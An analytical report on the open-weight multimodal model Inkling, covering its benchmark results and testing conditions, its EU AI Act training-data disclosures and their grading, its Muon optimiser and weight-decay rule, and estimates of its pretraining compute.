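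Qwen3-Omni's Audio MC score comes from less favourable conditions than Inkling's. Thinking Machines Lab says in a footnote that it tested the other models itself because they were not on the official leaderboard. But Scale AI's leaderboard listed Qwen3-Omni in April at 24.34%, which matches the company's figure. That entry is for the version without extended thinking, answering in speech, while Inkling reasons at length and answers in text. Models usually do slightly better in text. For example, Scale AI's scores for GPT-4o Audio Preview are 25.4% in text and 23.2% in speech. The 32-point gap would probably narrow considerably under equal conditions, but Inkling would still be well ahead if Qwen3-Omni improved as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

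The 66.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also hard to interpret. In October, the top three models on Scale AI's leaderboard scored 60.4%, 59.7% and 58.4%, and the third was Gemini 4 Argon, a newer Google model. The company's own test may have been more lenient than the official one. Its footnote implies that Inkling's 56.6% comes from the official leaderboard. If so, Inkling and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored ten points apart, were tested by different procedures. The three October leaders' scores each have a margin of error of more than four points, so an official score of 56.6% would be close to theirs.

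On VoiceBench, a program grades replies by looking for fixed strings of text, so a correct answer in the wrong format can count as wrong. Thinking Machines Lab added an instruction to follow the expected format. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) documents this sensitivity in Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier Alibaba model, whose score changed when a different prompt altered the format of its answers. Inkling leads the open models on VoiceBench by only two to five points, so a difference in instructions could account for part of the lead.

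The company also enlarged most smaller images before giving them to Inkling. The model card does not state whether rivals received enlarged images too.

Inkling's MMMU Pro score of 73.5% is its most independent figure, because Thinking Machines took it from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Hugging Face's launch article lists the score as 73.3%, a difference too small to affect any comparison.

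### Hugging Face's informal trials

Hugging Face's engineers tried Inkling on a handful of examples. For images, they photographed five questions on a screen, with watermarks to make them harder to read. The questions covered drug interactions, physics in two languages, law and an infographic about Arctic warming. Inkling tried each question at medium, high and maximum effort, and got 13 of the 15 attempts right. Both failures were on the infographic. At medium effort it gave a wrong answer, and at maximum effort it reached its 6,000-token limit before finishing.

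For audio, the engineers used six recordings, three with questions in Russian or Chinese and three with logic or counting problems. Inkling succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts and failed only on a logic problem at the lowest effort. The audio answers took 105 to 778 tokens, compared with 1,117 to 3,859 for the image answers it completed.

In both the image and audio tests, Inkling usually began by writing out the words in the image or recording. It then described the problem, considered each answer option and chose one. This works well for an exam question or a spoken instruction, where the words contain nearly everything the model needs. But mistakes in the transcript can carry through to the answer.

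Inkling can apparently also use information that a transcript omits. It correctly answered a question about whether a Chinese announcer's speaking rate changed in a recording, but the question had four options, so the correct answer could have been luck. Audio MC has a larger sample of such questions, with 42 of its 452 conversations depending on cues such as background noise or the speaker's voice. However, the company published no separate score for those conversations, and a model could score well on the whole test while ignoring such cues.

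### Independent results and newer open models

Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* provides a second independent image result. As of 1 September 2026, Inkling scored 78.5% and ranked 51st of 93 models, a list that includes closed models and many older ones. The table compares Inkling with some of the open-weight models that did better:

| Model | MMMU Pro, Vals AI |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.3% |
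| Kimi K2.5 | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 83.9% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 80.0% |
| Inkling | 78.5% |

Qwen 3.8 27B has only about 27 billion parameters, less than 3% of Inkling's total.

Inkling's 78.5% is no improvement on the 73.5% in the company's table, because Vals AI used questions with four answer options and the company's figure is for ten. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With n options, its score is

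k + (1 − k)/n

Both of Inkling's results then give a k of about 71%. The same calculation for Kimi K2.5 gives 72% with ten options and 79% with four. Kimi K2.5 gained more from the easier format than random guessing would explain, perhaps because it could rule out some of the wrong answers. Its lead over Inkling is therefore larger in Vals AI's table (5.8 points) than in the company's (1.5 points).

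Vals AI limited the output of reasoning models to 16,384 tokens, which could have cut off some of Inkling's longer attempts. The limit is unlikely to explain Inkling's rank, because Kimi K2.6 used more tokens per question on average and scored almost eight points higher.

Inkling is further behind the newest closed models. By November, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* included GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which lead with 89%, about 15 points above the score Artificial Analysis gave Inkling.

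Fewer open models compete with Inkling on audio than on images. At launch, Artificial Analysis called its combination of image and audio input "a key differentiator among open weights models". Kimi K3, the strongest open model in Vals AI's image results, has no documented audio input, according to *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026), which looked for models to test on sound recognition.

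Inkling has since lost some of that distinction. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested whether 30 model configurations understand what speakers mean and how an assistant should respond. One was Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is close to Inkling in size, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. It scored 52.4% overall, compared with 44.8% for the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni. The test also covered MiMo V2.6, but not Inkling. Apart from the possible entry on Scale AI's leaderboard, no independent audio score for Inkling appears to have come out by early December 2026, so its rank among the newest open audio models is unknown.

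### Evidence on the encoder-free design

Inkling's scores show that a large model can be competitive without separate encoders. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Omni both have such encoders. Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of Inkling on both MMMU Pro and CharXiv in Thinking Machines' table, and Qwen3-Omni scores about the same as Inkling or lower on all three audio tests.

The scores don't show that the design is better, because differences in size, data and training can easily outweigh the choice of input component. In the company's table, Kimi K2.6 scores four points above Kimi K2.5 on MMMU Pro, so the gap between two successive models from one developer is larger than the gap between Inkling and Kimi K2.5. Qwen3-Omni keeps up with Inkling on MMAU despite being much smaller, which could be due to its encoders or its training data.

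Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, looked inside two models without encoders: Inkling-Small, which takes in images and sound the same way as Inkling, and Google's Gemma 4 12B. They used OmniBench, whose questions require both a picture and a recording. In one version of the experiment, they processed the text, picture and recording separately through the early layers, then combined them. Accuracy stayed about the same when they combined them at any point up to layer 12, and fell when they combined them later. The early layers therefore seem to do much of what an encoder does, processing each medium largely on its own.

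These learned encoders work better for some tasks than others. Harwath and colleagues trained small programs to perform speech tasks using only the output of Inkling-Small's first 12 layers. The program for recognising emotions was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 67.6% when using HuBERT Large, a dedicated speech encoder. In speech recognition, the word error rate was 19.1% with Inkling-Small and 3.6% with HuBERT Large. The coarse timing of Inkling's audio tokens may contribute to the higher error rate. The experiment does not measure how well the complete model transcribes speech, since its remaining 30 layers can use context to correct errors.

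According to Harwath and colleagues, an encoder-free model probably spends part of its training relearning what a ready-made encoder already provides, and it is not yet clear whether the design improves performance. As a compromise, they suggest starting the early layers from the weights of a trained encoder.

Settling the question would require training two models, one with encoders and one without, on the same data and with the same total compute. The first model's total would have to include the compute used to train its encoders. Otherwise, it would benefit from extra training that wasn't counted.

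## The 45 trillion tokens of training data

Thinking Machines Lab announced that it pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, but it hasn't published how many tokens were of each type. Without large encoders, how well a model learns to handle images and sound depends heavily on how much of each it sees in training.

The total is hard to interpret without that breakdown, because tokens of different kinds aren't equivalent. A 1,200×800-pixel photograph takes 600 tokens, about as many as 450 words of English.

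The company also hasn't disclosed how many times the model was trained on the same material. Three passes over 15 trillion distinct tokens would make 45 trillion, and a model usually learns less from repeated text than from new text. It is also not known how much of the pretraining data came from other AI models. The announcement mentions such synthetic data, some of it from Kimi K2.5, only as the starting point for post-training.

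### Brackets instead of measurements

Thinking Machines Lab published a somewhat more detailed summary of the training content with the model to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The standard form offers three size ranges for each type of data, and the company ticked the highest for all four types. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the highest covers anything above that.

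The table converts the lower limit of each bracket into Inkling's tokens. Audio uses the default rate of 20 tokens per second. The real image sizes, video sizes and frame rates are undisclosed, so the other figures are for an assumed size of 1,200×800 pixels, with silent video at two frames per second. This video takes 600 tokens per second rather than 1,200 because the image component merges each pair of frames into one set of tokens.

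| Type | Box ticked | Tokens at the lower limit | Share of 45 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 22.2% |
| Images | More than 1 billion images | 0.6 trillion | 1.3% |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours | 0.07 trillion | 0.2% |
| Video | More than 1 million hours | 2.2 trillion | 4.8% |
| Sum | | 12.8 trillion | 28.5% |

The other 32 trillion tokens could be of any type. Under these assumptions, text could make up 22% to 94% of the total.

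The form and the announcement also measure training data differently. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the form covers every stage of training and reports the amount of data after filtering but before training begins, so a document should be counted once even if the model is trained on it several times. The 45 trillion figure covers only pretraining and probably includes repeats.

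### Where the data came from

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is the only dataset the company names, although the company also used public image-captioning datasets and other public collections of text, images, audio and video. The template requires developers to name any public dataset that supplies more than 3% of their public data of one type. The company wrote that its large datasets "include" Common Crawl, which suggests that the list is incomplete. It is possible that the list is complete and no public audio dataset supplied more than 3% of the public audio, but then the company must have used at least 34 of them.

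Common Crawl, the one source the company named, publishes a new version of its archive periodically, and the company didn't specify which versions it used. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, criticizes most developers for this omission. If developers specified the versions, outsiders could look up which pages the archive contained.

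Thinking Machines licensed text and images commercially from rightsholders. It also obtained private collections of text, images, audio and video from other third parties, and some of this material "may be subject to intellectual property protection". On the form, this second category covers only private data without a commercial licence from the rightsholders, so the company reports no such licence for any audio or video. The lack of a licence doesn't make the use unlawful, because some of the material is in the public domain and EU law allows companies to analyse protected works under certain conditions.

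The company's own crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, collected text and images in 2025 and 2026. They took web pages, PDFs, academic papers and code. The company also lists audio and video "from the public web" on the form. Its crawlers collected neither, so this material must have come through public datasets or suppliers.

Thinking Machines entered "N/A" for the crawlers' names. The template also requires a list of the top 10% of web domains by amount of content supplied or, for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The company listed no domains and instead described their subjects as academic, scientific, mathematical, code-related and general.

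The company answered "No" to both of the form's questions about user data, one on conversations with the model and one on the company's other products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* is less categorical, warning that training data may contain details that people share "publicly on the internet or with Thinking Machines Labs". But it describes the company's general practices, so the form is better evidence for Inkling.

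The synthetic data included text and images. The template requires the names of the models that generated it, but the company wrote only that it used "internal models and third party models". Kimi K2.5 belongs in this section, and the company had named it publicly in its announcement the same day. The company could correctly enter "N/A" under "model dependencies", because that field concerns models built by modifying someone else's.

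The form is also slightly inconsistent, because its description of the video data includes "generated video" but the company left the video box empty under synthetic data. The generated video may have come from ordinary graphics software, in which case it wouldn't count as AI-generated.

Outside vendors and experts also supplied specialised datasets, including some on safety. Of the languages, the company says only that the data is "multilingual, with languages including English", although the template calls for particular attention to the EU's official languages.

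### The July 2026 collection date

The form lists July 2026, the month of Inkling's release, as the latest date of data collection. This date is different from a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has little information about events because its pretraining data ends there.

Inkling's knowledge cutoff must be earlier than July. Pretraining and a long period of reinforcement learning both had to finish before the release on 15 July, so the main pretraining data can't include text collected that month. The form covers all stages of training, so July would be the correct answer even if only a small set of safety examples was added in the last days.

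The Thinking Machines Lab model card states that Inkling's knowledge stops at its "training cutoff" but doesn't give the date. Users can estimate it by turning off web search, asking about well-known events from successive months, and noting when the answers become unreliable. Reliability usually declines gradually because people keep writing about an event for years, so any collection contains less text about the most recent months.

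### The legal duty and copyright opt-outs

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether a developer used their material, so that they can enforce their rights. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, including those released with openly licensed weights. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

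The law also protects trade secrets. The European Commission wrote that developers don't have to disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources". Thinking Machines could therefore withhold the shares of text, images, audio and video. It had less freedom to withhold the domain list and the names of the models that generated the synthetic data, because the template explicitly requires both.

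EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. The form requires developers to describe how they respect these opt-outs. Thinking Machines answered that its policy is for crawlers and data partners to collect data legally, not to bypass passwords or other access controls, and to respect robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website doesn't want crawlers to visit.

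This answer describes what crawlers and partners should do, but not how the company checked that they did it. Robots.txt is also a limited tool for copyright holders, because only the person running a website can set it. A novelist can't use it to protect a book that someone else has posted. A website that wants to exclude only Thinking Machines needs the name of its crawler, which the company didn't give. A large part of the web data also came from Common Crawl, an archive that Thinking Machines doesn't control. The AI Accountability Lab cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls.

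Thinking Machines also stated that it had not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to respecting opt-outs. A developer can comply with the law without signing, but the company can't cite the code's commitments as evidence of what it does, so its own short policy statement matters more as evidence.

The company wrote that it takes steps to avoid collecting illegal content and "performs some filtering" to remove it, but did not describe a specific method.

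The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that more than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with European copyright rules. The Commission contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored earlier informal questions about copyright. Euractiv didn't name the recipients, so it is unknown whether Thinking Machines was among them.

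### A C+ for transparency and usefulness

The AI Accountability Lab grades these summaries with a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe in detail. It works like this:

1. An evaluator checks the summary against 242 criteria, such as whether it includes the developer's contact details, and gives each 0, 0.5 or 1 point. A second person verifies the result.
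2. Each criterion has a weight for its importance, and the evaluators leave out those that don't apply. A developer that used no synthetic data, for instance, loses nothing for not describing it.
3. The scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness form a transparency rating. Those for accessibility and comprehension form a usefulness rating, which reflects whether people could act on the information.

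On 20 July 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's evaluators gave Inkling's summary 67.23% for transparency and 70.77% for usefulness, both a C+. They found that it followed the template but lost points mainly for general answers where the template encourages detail. It scored lowest on crawled data (57% for transparency and 40% for usefulness) and public datasets (54% for transparency).

The totals depend a good deal on the weighting. Simple averages of the section scores would be 78% and 80%, so the weak sections must count for more than the strong ones. That seems reasonable, since a copyright holder cares more about which websites a company crawled than about whether the form has a version number.

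The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how well it treated the data or whether it obeyed the law. The section containing the brief copyright policy, for example, got 100% for transparency. Consistency was 100% throughout, despite the mismatch over generated video, because that score covers terminology, format and structure. The method also treats optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who disclose more than they must, so a summary that meets only the legal minimum can't get full marks.

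Willison found little in the company's general data statement and thought two passages summed it up. In one, the company acknowledges that the data may include protected works. In the other, it lists the sources as the open internet, public repositories and third parties. The statement gives the quantity only as "trillions of tokens". Its headings closely follow the list of topics in a California law that requires developers to publish training-data summaries, which may explain why it is so general.

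The European form gives more information than the document Willison criticised, but NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Inkling lists the sizes of the text, image, audio and video data as "Undisclosed".

### What other open-weight developers disclose

By early December 2026, the researchers had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that in their view should have one but apparently didn't. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives these grades to some of the open-weight models:

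| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | C+ | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Inkling is in the upper half of the full list. It does slightly better than most of the large commercial models, including closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a C+ and a D+. The list has no summary for any of Moonshot AI's Kimi models.

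The developers with the highest scores had less to report. Maynard compared published summaries and found that those from open labs covered only text, while those from Google, Meta and OpenAI also covered images, audio and video. Apertus and SmolLM3 have no usefulness score for crawled data, which suggests that their developers reported no crawling of their own and so did not have to answer the questions on which Inkling lost the most points.

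NVIDIA is a fairer comparison, because its Nemotron 3 family includes a model that takes in images and sound. NVIDIA's B for transparency suggests that a large company working with several media can disclose somewhat more than Thinking Machines did.

Many of Inkling's omissions are common among developers. As of August, the researchers had found no developer that listed the specific websites it crawled, and several besides Thinking Machines did not name their crawlers.

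### Why developers withhold detail

Thinking Machines hasn't explained why it disclosed so little. Developers usually cite competition. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets", and the European Commission accepted that how developers select and process data can be commercially sensitive. Thinking Machines attributes the strong results of the much smaller Inkling-Small partly to better pretraining data, so a competitor could presumably learn something valuable from the exact mix.

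Secrecy is a weaker justification for some of the other omissions. A crawler normally gives its name to every website it visits, and the company had already revealed one of the models behind its synthetic data.

Developers also have a legal incentive to be vague, because a detailed list of sources would help copyright holders sue them. According to the AI Accountability Lab, none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it had examined by August. The summaries have therefore been of little help to the people the law was meant to serve, though this doesn't prove that developers left the sources out to avoid lawsuits.

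Some critics blame the rules as much as the companies. When the template came out, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) warned that it "may not deliver the accountability it promises". In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that disclosure won't make developers accountable if their practices and the reasons behind them stay hidden.

Inkling's model card states that data processing "may include deduplication and filtering", but does not specify which steps the company took or how much material they removed. Even a complete list of sources would therefore not show how much of each source remained in the training data, since filtering could remove most of a large source and very little of a small one.

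## Optimiser, hardware and training compute

During pretraining, the training program processed the 45 trillion tokens in batches and adjusted Inkling's parameters after each batch. The optimiser is the rule that sets the direction and size of each adjustment. Thinking Machines Lab used two optimisers, Muon for the large weight matrices and Adam for the other parameters. The company did not publish the amount of compute used for pretraining, but its other figures imply about 1.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, slightly above a threshold in European law.

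### From gradient to update

After each batch, the program computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the prediction penalty. The simplest optimiser moves every parameter w against its gradient g:

w ← w − ηg

The learning rate η sets the step size. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02. This rule works poorly in large models, because the gradient from one batch is noisy and a step that suits one parameter can be far too big for another.

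Adam, long the standard choice, keeps two running averages for each parameter: m for the gradient and v for its square. It then computes

w ← w − η m/√v

Under Adam, a parameter whose gradients stay near 2 and one whose gradients stay near 0.002 both move by about the learning rate, η. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026), a study from NVIDIA, points out that Adam rescales each number separately, without using the structure of the matrix it belongs to. Muon treats the matrix as a whole.

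### Muon's step on a small matrix

A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and an update usually changes its effect on some vectors much more than on others. Suppose the momentum, which is the running average of the gradients, is a matrix M with the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). M turns the vector (1, 1) into (9, 9), which is nine times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Using M directly as the update would therefore give it a strength of 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Muon keeps both directions but makes their strengths equal.

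| Update | Rows | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 9 | 1 |
| Adam's first step | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

On its first step, Adam has no earlier gradients to average, so it reduces each number in the gradient to its sign. Here, that removes the weaker direction completely. Later steps are less extreme.

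In general, any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and Σ contains the strengths, or singular values. Muon leaves out Σ and updates the weights with UVᵀ. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation that needs only matrix multiplication, the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides M by its overall size to get X, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

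*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) uses five rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. In the example, the strengths are 0.99 and 0.11 after the division, 0.71 and 0.37 after one round, 1.11 and 1.05 after two, and 0.70 and 0.75 after five. The five rounds make a nine-to-one ratio nearly even, although the strengths do not settle at exactly 1.

### Which parameters each optimiser trained

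Thinking Machines has not said which matrices it counts as large. Akhtar and colleagues follow the usual division, using Muon for the attention and feed-forward matrices and Adam for the embeddings, the output layer and small parameters. If Thinking Machines did the same, it trained about 944 billion of the 947 billion parameters in Inkling's configuration with Muon.

Inkling's short convolutions were probably trained with Adam. Khona and colleagues found that models with Mamba layers, which contain similar small filters, learned better with Adam on those filters and Muon on the large matrices.

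Muon also uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two, according to PyTorch. At four bytes per number, this saves about 3.8 TB for a model of Inkling's size.

Muon's drawback is extra arithmetic. Five rounds of the iteration on all of Inkling's expert matrices take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per update. The batch size is undisclosed, but if it were the 25 million tokens that Khona and colleagues used as their baseline, the rest of the training step would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and Muon would add only about 1%.

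Inkling's design helps keep this figure low because its experts are small, and the computation needed for the iteration rises steeply with matrix size. *Dion3* (2026) lists small expert matrices among the reasons Moonshot AI could use Muon on a trillion-parameter model. Another was how Moonshot's software happened to divide the matrices among chips. Adam can update each slice of a matrix separately, but Muon needs the whole matrix, which may require a lot of communication between chips.

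### How much compute Muon saves

Most studies compare Muon with AdamW, the version of Adam with a separate weight decay term, and their results differ widely. Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that Muon was about twice as efficient. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that Muon's speedup fell from 1.3 to 1.4 times in models below a billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, Muon would offer little benefit for a model like Inkling.

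In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen settings in the larger models explain much of the disagreement. When they scaled the learning rate and weight decay correctly with model size, the speedup stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with incorrect scaling it quickly vanished. These measurements are delicate because a 2% difference in the penalty can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.55 times.

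These figures measure training arithmetic or tokens rather than time. Akhtar and colleagues trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters and found that Muon did better than AdamW after training on the same amount of data, but worse after training for the same time. Muon's steps took more than half of the training time in those runs. However, they used batches of only 4,096 tokens and had not optimised their code for speed, so the result is weak evidence about a large run.

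Khona and colleagues ran tests closer to Inkling's case, training Mixture-of-Experts models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW overall and stayed stable with much larger batches, which let developers spread the work over more chips. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the mathematics average from 84.0 to 80.8.

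That experiment used about 5 × 10²² operations, less than 0.5% of the estimate for Inkling. Developers have trained much larger models with Muon, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5. Those models show that Muon works at that scale, but not how much it saves. A saving of 10% to 35% compared with AdamW is a reasonable guess for Inkling, but Thinking Machines published no comparison.

### Weight decay and the squared learning rate

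Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If U is the optimiser's update and λ the strength of the decay, the weights W change as follows:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU

Developers introduced weight decay to stop models from memorising their training examples. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) explains that, because large language models see so much data, developers now use weight decay mainly to keep training stable.

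Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, one of the two papers the company cites for its rule, describe a balance between growth and decay. They model training as a random walk. Updates that point in random directions make the weights longer on average, by η²C in squared length, where C is the squared length of U. Decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two effects cancel when

‖W‖² = ηC / (2λ)

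This formula includes the learning rate, which developers normally lower as training goes on. If they cut it to a tenth, the weights drift towards a length about 3.2 times smaller. An update of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one, so the weights change direction faster than the developers intended.

The remedy is to lower λ in step with the learning rate, by replacing it with λη/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate of the run. The shrinkage per step is then η²λ/η_max, which is proportional to the square of the learning rate. The current learning rate drops out of the balance:

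‖W‖² = η_max C / (2λ)

The table applies both formulas with C = 1, λ = 0.1 and a highest learning rate of 0.01.

| Learning rate | Squared length with constant λ | Squared length with the squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025), the second paper the company cites, proposes this correction. Defazio trained a model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens. With ordinary weight decay, the gradients more than doubled in size towards the end of training. The correction removed most of this rise and lowered the loss.

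Defazio's derivation strictly covers only layers followed directly by normalisation, which most transformer layers are not. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, derived the same rule from the simpler assumption that updates eventually become independent of the weights. Chou also tested the geometric argument behind the earlier work by cancelling the part of each update's effect that the argument relies on, and an image model's accuracy barely changed (77.15% instead of 77.45%). Both derivations support the rule, but the reason it works is disputed.

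Thinking Machines reports that tying weight decay to the squared learning rate kept the overall size of the weights stable in runs of different lengths, but it gave no measurements. The closest outside test is by Apte, who used the same rule with Muon on Mixture-of-Experts models. In the largest model, with 932 million parameters, the weights stayed roughly constant in size, and the model took 264,000 steps to reach a penalty that took 374,000 with constant decay. Other settings were identical in both versions, so tuning the constant-decay version separately might narrow the gap.

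The rule is likely to matter more in long runs, because Defazio did not see the growth in gradients after only 10 billion tokens. Inkling's run was long, with about 1,100 training tokens per active parameter, compared with about 600 in Apte's experiments.

### What "inspired by modular manifolds" means

The company also writes that research on modular manifolds inspired its "hyperparameter schedules". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate, and a schedule changes them during training. Thinking Machines Lab published the research in September 2025 in Jeremy Bernstein's essay *Modular Manifolds*.

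A manifold is a curved surface that looks flat up close, like the surface of a sphere. Bernstein proposes keeping each weight matrix on such a surface throughout training, so that it can't grow or shrink out of control. The main example is the set of matrices whose singular values all equal one. Manifold Muon, a version of Muon for this surface, finds the best step along the surface, takes it, and then moves the matrix back onto the surface, because the curvature leaves it slightly off.

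"Modular" refers to combining layers. Changing the weights of one layer may affect the model's output more than the same change in another. The theory tracks this sensitivity as layers are combined and uses it to divide the learning rate among them.

The essay tests manifold Muon only on a small image classifier, in training runs of less than a minute. Manifold Muon reached higher accuracy than AdamW but took longer per step. Bernstein presents the work as an introduction to a research area, not as a finished method for large models.

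The announcement says the research inspired the schedules, but it does not say that Inkling's weights stayed on a manifold or that the company used manifold Muon. The use of weight decay suggests that the weights did not stay on one, since a fixed surface would already control their size. Anyone can test this for the surface in Bernstein's main example by computing the singular values of a few of the released weight matrices. If the values vary widely, the finished model does not lie on that surface.

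### Signs of tuning on small models

Red Hat AI's copy of the configuration sets "logits_mup_width_multiplier" to 24. Logits are the scores the model computes for each token in the vocabulary. "Mup", or μP, stands for maximal update parameterization, a method for choosing training settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one.

Developers need such a method because the best learning rate usually changes with a model's width, and testing many on a model as large as Inkling would cost too much. μP adjusts the starting weights, learning rates and output scores so that the best settings stay nearly the same as width changes. For example, each output score is a sum with one term for every number in the token's vector. Training tends to align these terms, so a model 24 times as wide would produce scores up to 24 times as large. μP divides the scores by 24 to cancel this growth.

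The file records only a multiplier of 24. Inkling's vectors have 6,144 numbers, which is 24 times 256, so Thinking Machines probably tuned its settings on models 256 numbers wide and then transferred them to Inkling.

Inkling's attention scores use an unusually small scaling factor, 1/128, which is a second clue pointing to μP, because μP also calls for dividing by the full head size. Muon would have made the transfer easier because, according to Qiu and colleagues, its learning rate depends only on the ratio between a matrix's output and input widths, which stays the same when both grow 24-fold. Adam's learning rate would have to fall to 1/24 of its original value. Qiu and colleagues also found that the best learning rate could still drift as real models got wider, so μP reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for tuning on large models.

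### Estimating the pretraining compute

The standard estimate multiplies the active parameters by the training tokens and by six. Each parameter takes part in two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the program computes the gradients. For Inkling this gives

6 × 41 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹² ≈ 1.11 × 10²⁵ operations

The result depends on which parameters count as active. The company's figure of 41 billion includes both embedding tables in full. Some researchers leave both out, as *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* does in its compute figures.

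| Parameters counted | Active parameters | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Company's figure | 41 billion | 1.11 × 10²⁵ |
| Without the input table | 39.8 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Without either embedding table | 38.6 billion | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |

The formula also leaves out several kinds of work:

- **Attention over earlier tokens.** This would add about 3% if all training sequences had 8,192 tokens, 8% at 32,768 and 59% at 262,144. The actual lengths are undisclosed.
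- **The eight draft layers.** With about 5.3 billion parameters, they would add roughly 13% if the company trained them throughout pretraining.
- **Post-training.** Reinforcement learning alone involved over 30 million attempts by the model.
- **Experiments and discarded runs.** Their number and size are unknown, and so is the compute that other models spent on writing synthetic data.

All of these would raise the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the research organisation calculates training compute for the models in its database. It uses indirect methods when developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, but these aren't needed for Inkling because Thinking Machines published both numbers in the formula. Epoch AI appears not to have published its own estimate for Inkling as of early December 2026. The result for Inkling is about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that Epoch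 AI estimates xAI's Grok-3 exceeded in February 2025.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites this as an example of governments using compute to decide which models face extra requirements. In the EU, these include testing the model for serious risks, reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

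The three pretraining estimates are only 4% to 11% above the 10²⁵ threshold, so ordinary differences in method can change whether an estimate exceeds it. The lowest estimate would fall just below the threshold if the company had trained on 43 trillion tokens and rounded up to 45 trillion.

Inkling probably still exceeds the threshold, because the Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, which includes reinforcement learning and the attention arithmetic that the formula leaves out. The company could calculate the total from its records of how many chips it used, for how long and how efficiently.

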